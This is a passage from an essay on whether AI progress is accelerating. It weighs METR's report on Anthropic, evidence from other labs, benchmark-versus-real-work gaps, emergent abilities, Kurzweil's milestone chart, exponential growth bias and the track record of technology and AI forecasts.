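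Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that its researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

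### Evidence from other companies

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article by the news site Decrypt. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One recent model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. A month later, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

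Evidence from OpenAI points towards acceleration. A METR note of 24 November discusses the company's newly published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but METR wanted more data before interpreting this.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Companies may use AI differently in their research, and both indexes are internal, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other. METR's report is more independent than a company's account of itself, but its evidence is mostly secret. There is fairly good evidence that one leading company sped up, and much weaker evidence that the whole industry did.

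### Benchmarks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have argued that the returns to AI development diminish and that AI's performance on real work lags behind its benchmark scores. METR's own studies provide some of the best evidence of this lag. In its randomized trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. In March 2026, METR reported that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

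AI's performance on real work can lag behind its benchmark scores without improving more slowly, though. If the lag were always a year, both would improve at the same rate. By May 2026, technical workers in a METR survey typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, although METR doubted that the true gain was so large.

Revenue is a less subjective measure, because customers have little reason to keep paying for high scores alone. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even if each company's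 own growth rate stayed the same.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers posted online did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Counts of discoveries give more varied results. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects public records up to August.

| Record | Earlier pace | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
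| Security flaws reported in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws reported in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers a month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the Stockfish chess program | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of acceleration |

Reports of security flaws rose sharply, but the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose much less. METR also found no clear acceleration in several other efforts to make algorithms faster, which it considered puzzling because companies often announce such improvements. AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, companies may keep algorithms secret, or people may be spending more on finding security flaws. If spending has risen, part of the increase in reports would reflect greater demand rather than more capable AI.

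### Can smooth scores produce abrupt results?

Researchers had an early version of this argument over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, models did no better than chance at arithmetic up to a certain size, above which their performance rose quickly.

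Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Suppose each sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it solves 3% of the sums. At 80% it solves 33%, and at 95% it solves 77%. Its accuracy per digit can therefore rise smoothly while the share of correct sums stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave partial credit, the sudden improvements in arithmetic largely disappeared.

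All-or-nothing scoring does explain the sudden jumps in measured capability, but the jumps still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from four correct digits out of five. The effect is stronger in long tasks. If a task has 1,000 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right succeeds more than a third of the time.

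Mathematics in 2026 is a much more important example. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery. By August 2026, METR counted three results obtained with AI that year on well-known lists of open problems, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It called this only weak evidence of acceleration. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was found with AI.

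None of this required a jump in the models' underlying ability. A conjecture is either proved or not, so years of improvement that fall short of a proof add nothing to the count of solved problems. Researchers can also run a model many times and keep only the attempts that pass a check. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing at least one solution. If the chance per attempt rises to one in 10,000, that figure rises to about 63%. On a benchmark that allows one attempt per problem, the model would score close to zero in both cases.

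Testing models on famous unsolved problems also makes steady progress look more abrupt. Mathematicians have already solved most of the famous problems they were able to solve, so those that remain tend to be slightly too hard for them. A model that improves steadily across the range of human ability will solve almost none of these for a long time, and may then solve many within a few months.

Solutions to the many smaller problems posed by Paul Erdős increased in 2026 before the most famous results arrived, which gave some warning, although METR considers the dates of those solutions unreliable. This favours Christiano's expectation that weaker versions of an ability come first. But someone who followed only the famous problems would have seen almost nothing until 2026, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected people to experience.

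### Capability has no natural unit

Describing AI progress as a straight line or an exponential takes more than data, because the data fit both equally well. Define a new measure of capability, X = e^C, and a new measure of difficulty, Y = e^D. The index equation then becomes

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

Using X instead of C leaves the predicted score of every model on every benchmark unchanged. But C rises by a steady 0.55 a year, while X grows by 73% a year. Benchmark results cannot show which of the two is the true measure of capability.

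The claim that returns diminish also depends on the measure used. Suppose that developers use five times as much computing power each year. Each fivefold increase adds the same 0.55 units on the index, so every additional unit takes more computing power than the last. For the same models, each fivefold increase multiplies the length of tasks on the time horizon by 7.6, so returns are rising.

Some findings depend less on the choice of unit than others. If C suddenly goes from gaining 0.5 a year to gaining 1, the growth rate of X doubles at the same moment, and so does the slope on any other scale that stretches C smoothly. Epoch AI's two lines describe a break of this kind. But some smooth change of scale will always turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. METR's comparison of one recent year with the two before it also depends on the unit, because it assumes that a point at the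 top of the index is worth as much as a point lower down.

Time horizons measure the task rather than the ability to do it, even though hours have a natural zero and can double. Doubling the horizon from one minute to two may take a very different improvement in ability from doubling it from one month to two. An AI system that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon even though its ability was finite. The horizon could therefore follow a hyperbola to infinity at a definite date only because AI had caught up with people.

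## Milestone lists, human intuition and the record of forecasts

AI benchmarks cover only a few years, but claims that progress has sped up over thousands or billions of years often rest on opinions about which events were important. The best-known example is the chart of milestones in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

### The chart of milestones

The chart runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, Kurzweil's notes on the chart's sources, the horizontal axis gives the time since each event and the vertical axis gives the time from that event to the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. On one of the lists behind the chart, agriculture began 10,000 years ago and the next milestone came 5,000 years later. The industrial revolution began 225 years ago and the next milestone came 125 years later. Each gap is about half the time since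 the earlier event, so the points fall near a straight line.

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law*, claims that the time between major changes of approach now halves every decade. The line on the chart instead describes a pattern such as milestones 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many fitting in before today. Korotayev (2018) points out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that this curve is a hyperbola. The curve he fits becomes infinite around 2029, and a similar list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives 2027. Korotayev nevertheless expects progress to start slowing down around then.

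The journalist Kevin Drum asked in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) why the chart didn't show the Singularity as imminent instead of forty years away. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis. He is right, because the present is at distance zero, which is infinitely far along a logarithmic scale, so the chart can't show the future. But then the chart can't support his forecast of exponential progress either, and he needs his other graphs for that, such as those of computing power.

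### How a list can create acceleration

The line can also appear when nothing has accelerated. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) supposes that a writer wants to cover a very long period but also include recent events. The obvious solution is a timeline marked 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, with events spread evenly along it. If two neighbouring events have ages t₁ and t₂, even spacing means that t₂/t₁ is constant. Then (t₂ − t₁)/t₁ is constant too, so the gap between events is proportional to their distance from the present, as on Kurzweil's chart.

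For example, suppose people made one important invention every ten years for the last 10,000 years. A complete list would have 1,000 entries and a constant gap, so the chart would be flat. A writer who instead picks one invention from 10 to 20 years ago, one from 20 to 40, one from 40 to 80 and so on will have about ten entries, with gaps that roughly double going back. The chart would then slope only because the writer left out more of the distant past.

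The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar argument about memory in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He first presents his own list, in which each interval is half as long as the last and history converges around 2040. He then warns readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to see it happen. He suggests that a historian in 1525 could have noticed that Europeans began printing books around 1444, reached America 48 years later and started the Reformation about 24 years after that. Continuing that pattern gives a convergence in 1540. Such patterns may appear because people give about as much space in memory to the last century as to the two centuries before it.

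Much of Kurzweil's data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who became one of his critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admits that only twelve of his fifteen lists were independent. He had added the dates to one himself and filled another with his own guesses, and some of the data came from a biology professor's class assignment. He also recalls a woman who told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he doubts that Thomas Edison would have agreed.

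Kurzweil's defence is that he didn't choose the events. In his TED talk *The accelerating power of technology* (Kurzweil, 2005), he says he took fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who "were not trying to make my point". The lists disagreed about details, such as when agriculture began, but all formed the same line. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to fit a line, but it doesn't answer Schmidhuber's objection, because the lists' authors were all modern and could share the habit of remembering recent events in more detail. Lists from earlier centuries would be a better test. If their milestones also crowded towards the time they were written, memory would explain much of the pattern.

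Some acceleration over the whole period is surely real. Archaeological finds show that people made similar stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But we can't tell from the chart how much of its slope is real, so it is very weak evidence for any particular curve.

### Modis's own forecasts

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of list. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The change is then

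change = constant / time to next milestone

An exponential fitted to these values predicted milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change soon after 2022. A bell-shaped curve, which would mean that change was already near its peak, predicted the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. When Modis reviewed these forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he saw none of the three milestones the exponential had predicted and concluded that there was no need for a Singularity.

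In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years before the date his curve had given. His refitted curve puts the next milestone around 2050. Oddly, under his definition, the amount of change he attributes to the internet rose by about a third because AI arrived 28 years after the internet milestone instead of 38.

He argues that memory can't explain his results because the greatest milestones stay important and people usually recognize them at once. His own record counts against this, because in 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for the next milestone. That autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers now regard that win as the start of the current AI boom.

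### Do people extrapolate in straight lines?

Kurzweil (2005), in a talk also called *Kurzweil's Law*, said people doubt his forecasts because they mistake short stretches of an exponential for straight lines. He advised looking at the last twenty years to judge the next ten. By his own figures, this method still underestimates future progress. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the next ten years will bring as much progress as all of history so far, while the last twenty years brought only three quarters as much.

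Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate compounding "exponential growth bias". In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so the answer is around 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growth processes.

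Most of these people weren't drawing straight lines, though. Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe the answers well with an exponential that had too small an exponent, plus an upward correction. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) later measured the bias with a number, α, that runs from 0 to 1. In their model, someone asked how many times over a sum will grow at a rate i for T years answers

(1 + α·i)^T + (1 − α)·i·T

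This formula is correct when α = 1 and gives a straight line when α = 0. At 5% a year for 40 years, money grows sevenfold. Someone with α = 0.5 expects it to grow 3.7-fold, and someone with α = 0 expects threefold. About a third of a representative sample of Americans ignored compounding completely, as Kurzweil describes, but most people allow for some.

Researchers also studied the bias during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans remembered the recent growth in cases as closer to linear than it had been. In two further experiments, telling people about the bias raised their estimates of future growth and their support for social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked people how many cases there would be after 30 days if 974 cases grew by 26% a day. The answer is about a million, and more than 90% of participants guessed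 too low. Participants did much better when told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate.

Training can also change what people do. In a field experiment in rural China, Changcheng Song found that explaining compound interest raised pension contributions by about 40%. So explanations and better units can reduce the bias, but Wagenaar and Sagaria's result suggests they don't reliably remove it.

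These experiments can't show which curve technology follows, because the researchers chose problems where the exponential answer was correct. Growth outside the laboratory may not be exponential, or may not stay exponential. US total factor productivity has followed a line more closely than an exponential since World War II. If COVID-19 cases had kept growing by 26% a day for three months, there would have been more cases than people on Earth.

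### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade both sets on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results for 2009, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports those for 2019.

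| Predictions for | Graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (172 statements) | 9 volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 (172 statements) | Volunteers from the site Youtopia | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 (105 statements) | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 by another count. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

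These scores are hard to judge without knowing how other people would have done. Some predictions were almost certain to come true. Kurzweil wrongly expected intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but he scored a separate point for saying that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Other predictions were bold for 1999, such as that databases would store nearly everything people did and that privacy would remain a major political issue.

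Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware and biology but more accurate about software. He expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in chips by 2019, which didn't happen, but speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough for everyday use. The graders unanimously rejected five of the predictions for 2019, most of which involved virtual touch or lifelike 3D images. Two others, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but true for much of 2020, because the pandemic suddenly increased demand for the technology, which had hardly changed.

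One of Kurzweil's boldest forecasts has done well so far: that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass, but Kurzweil was much closer than people who thought such a machine was a century away.

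### Forecasts that were too cautious or too bold

Official projections of solar power are the standard example of projections that were too cautious. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, or 12% growth a year. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 1,400 gigawatts by 2023, or 34% growth a year. Astral Codex Ten describes how the IEA kept assuming in later projections that yearly installations would level off, while they kept rising. The IEA calls these figures scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, but that hardly excuses making the same error for so many years.

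These forecasters assumed that a trend had already gone too far to continue, so their error wasn't simply drawing a straight line through exponential data. The United Nations made the same assumption about countries with falling birth rates, where it repeatedly and wrongly expected a steady decline to flatten out.

Modis made this mistake with the internet. In 2012 he repeated a forecast that the share of people online would stay near 72% in the United States and 67% in the European Union, and reach a ceiling of 33% elsewhere within ten years. The share is now above 90% in both and around 70% elsewhere. He was right that such growth must follow an S-curve, since no more than 100% of people can be online, but he put the ceiling far too low.

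Supersonic travel shows the opposite error. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only 14 Concordes entered service with airlines, and the last retired in 2003. The aircraft worked, but it was too noisy and expensive for most routes.

With fusion power, the technology itself has taken longer. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within twenty years. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put into the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released. Seventy-one years after Bhabha's prediction, no fusion plant supplies customers with electricity.

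Richard Albright (2002) compared fields more systematically, using 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. His judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Kurzweil's results are similar. Since the 1960s, extrapolating exponential growth has worked well for computing but poorly for aircraft and medicine. A forecaster's success is therefore evidence that a rule worked in one field and period, but it can't establish a general law of progress, especially when people remember the successful forecasters and forget the others.

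### Forecasting panels on AI

In recent years, forecasters have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast for June 2022 was 13%, but the actual score was 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2025 it published the probabilities both groups had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

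| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but they also expected slower progress than occurred. Anyone who underestimated AI in general would probably get all four wrong, so these aren't independent failures. Still, the superforecasters' good record on elections and wars didn't carry over to AI.

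In another study, from 2025, the institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The typical answer was after 2030. When researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a team.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. In an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024, several hundred people predicted AI results for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly close on average, with errors in both directions, but they expected only a little over half of the revenue that leading AI companies earned.

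Some forecasts have been too bold. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the milestone would arrive about a year late, in early 2028. But the grade covers only 2025, so it leaves out most of the acceleration that METR later reported at Anthropic.

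In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of more than 300 experts, whom it plans to survey for several years. The experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics.
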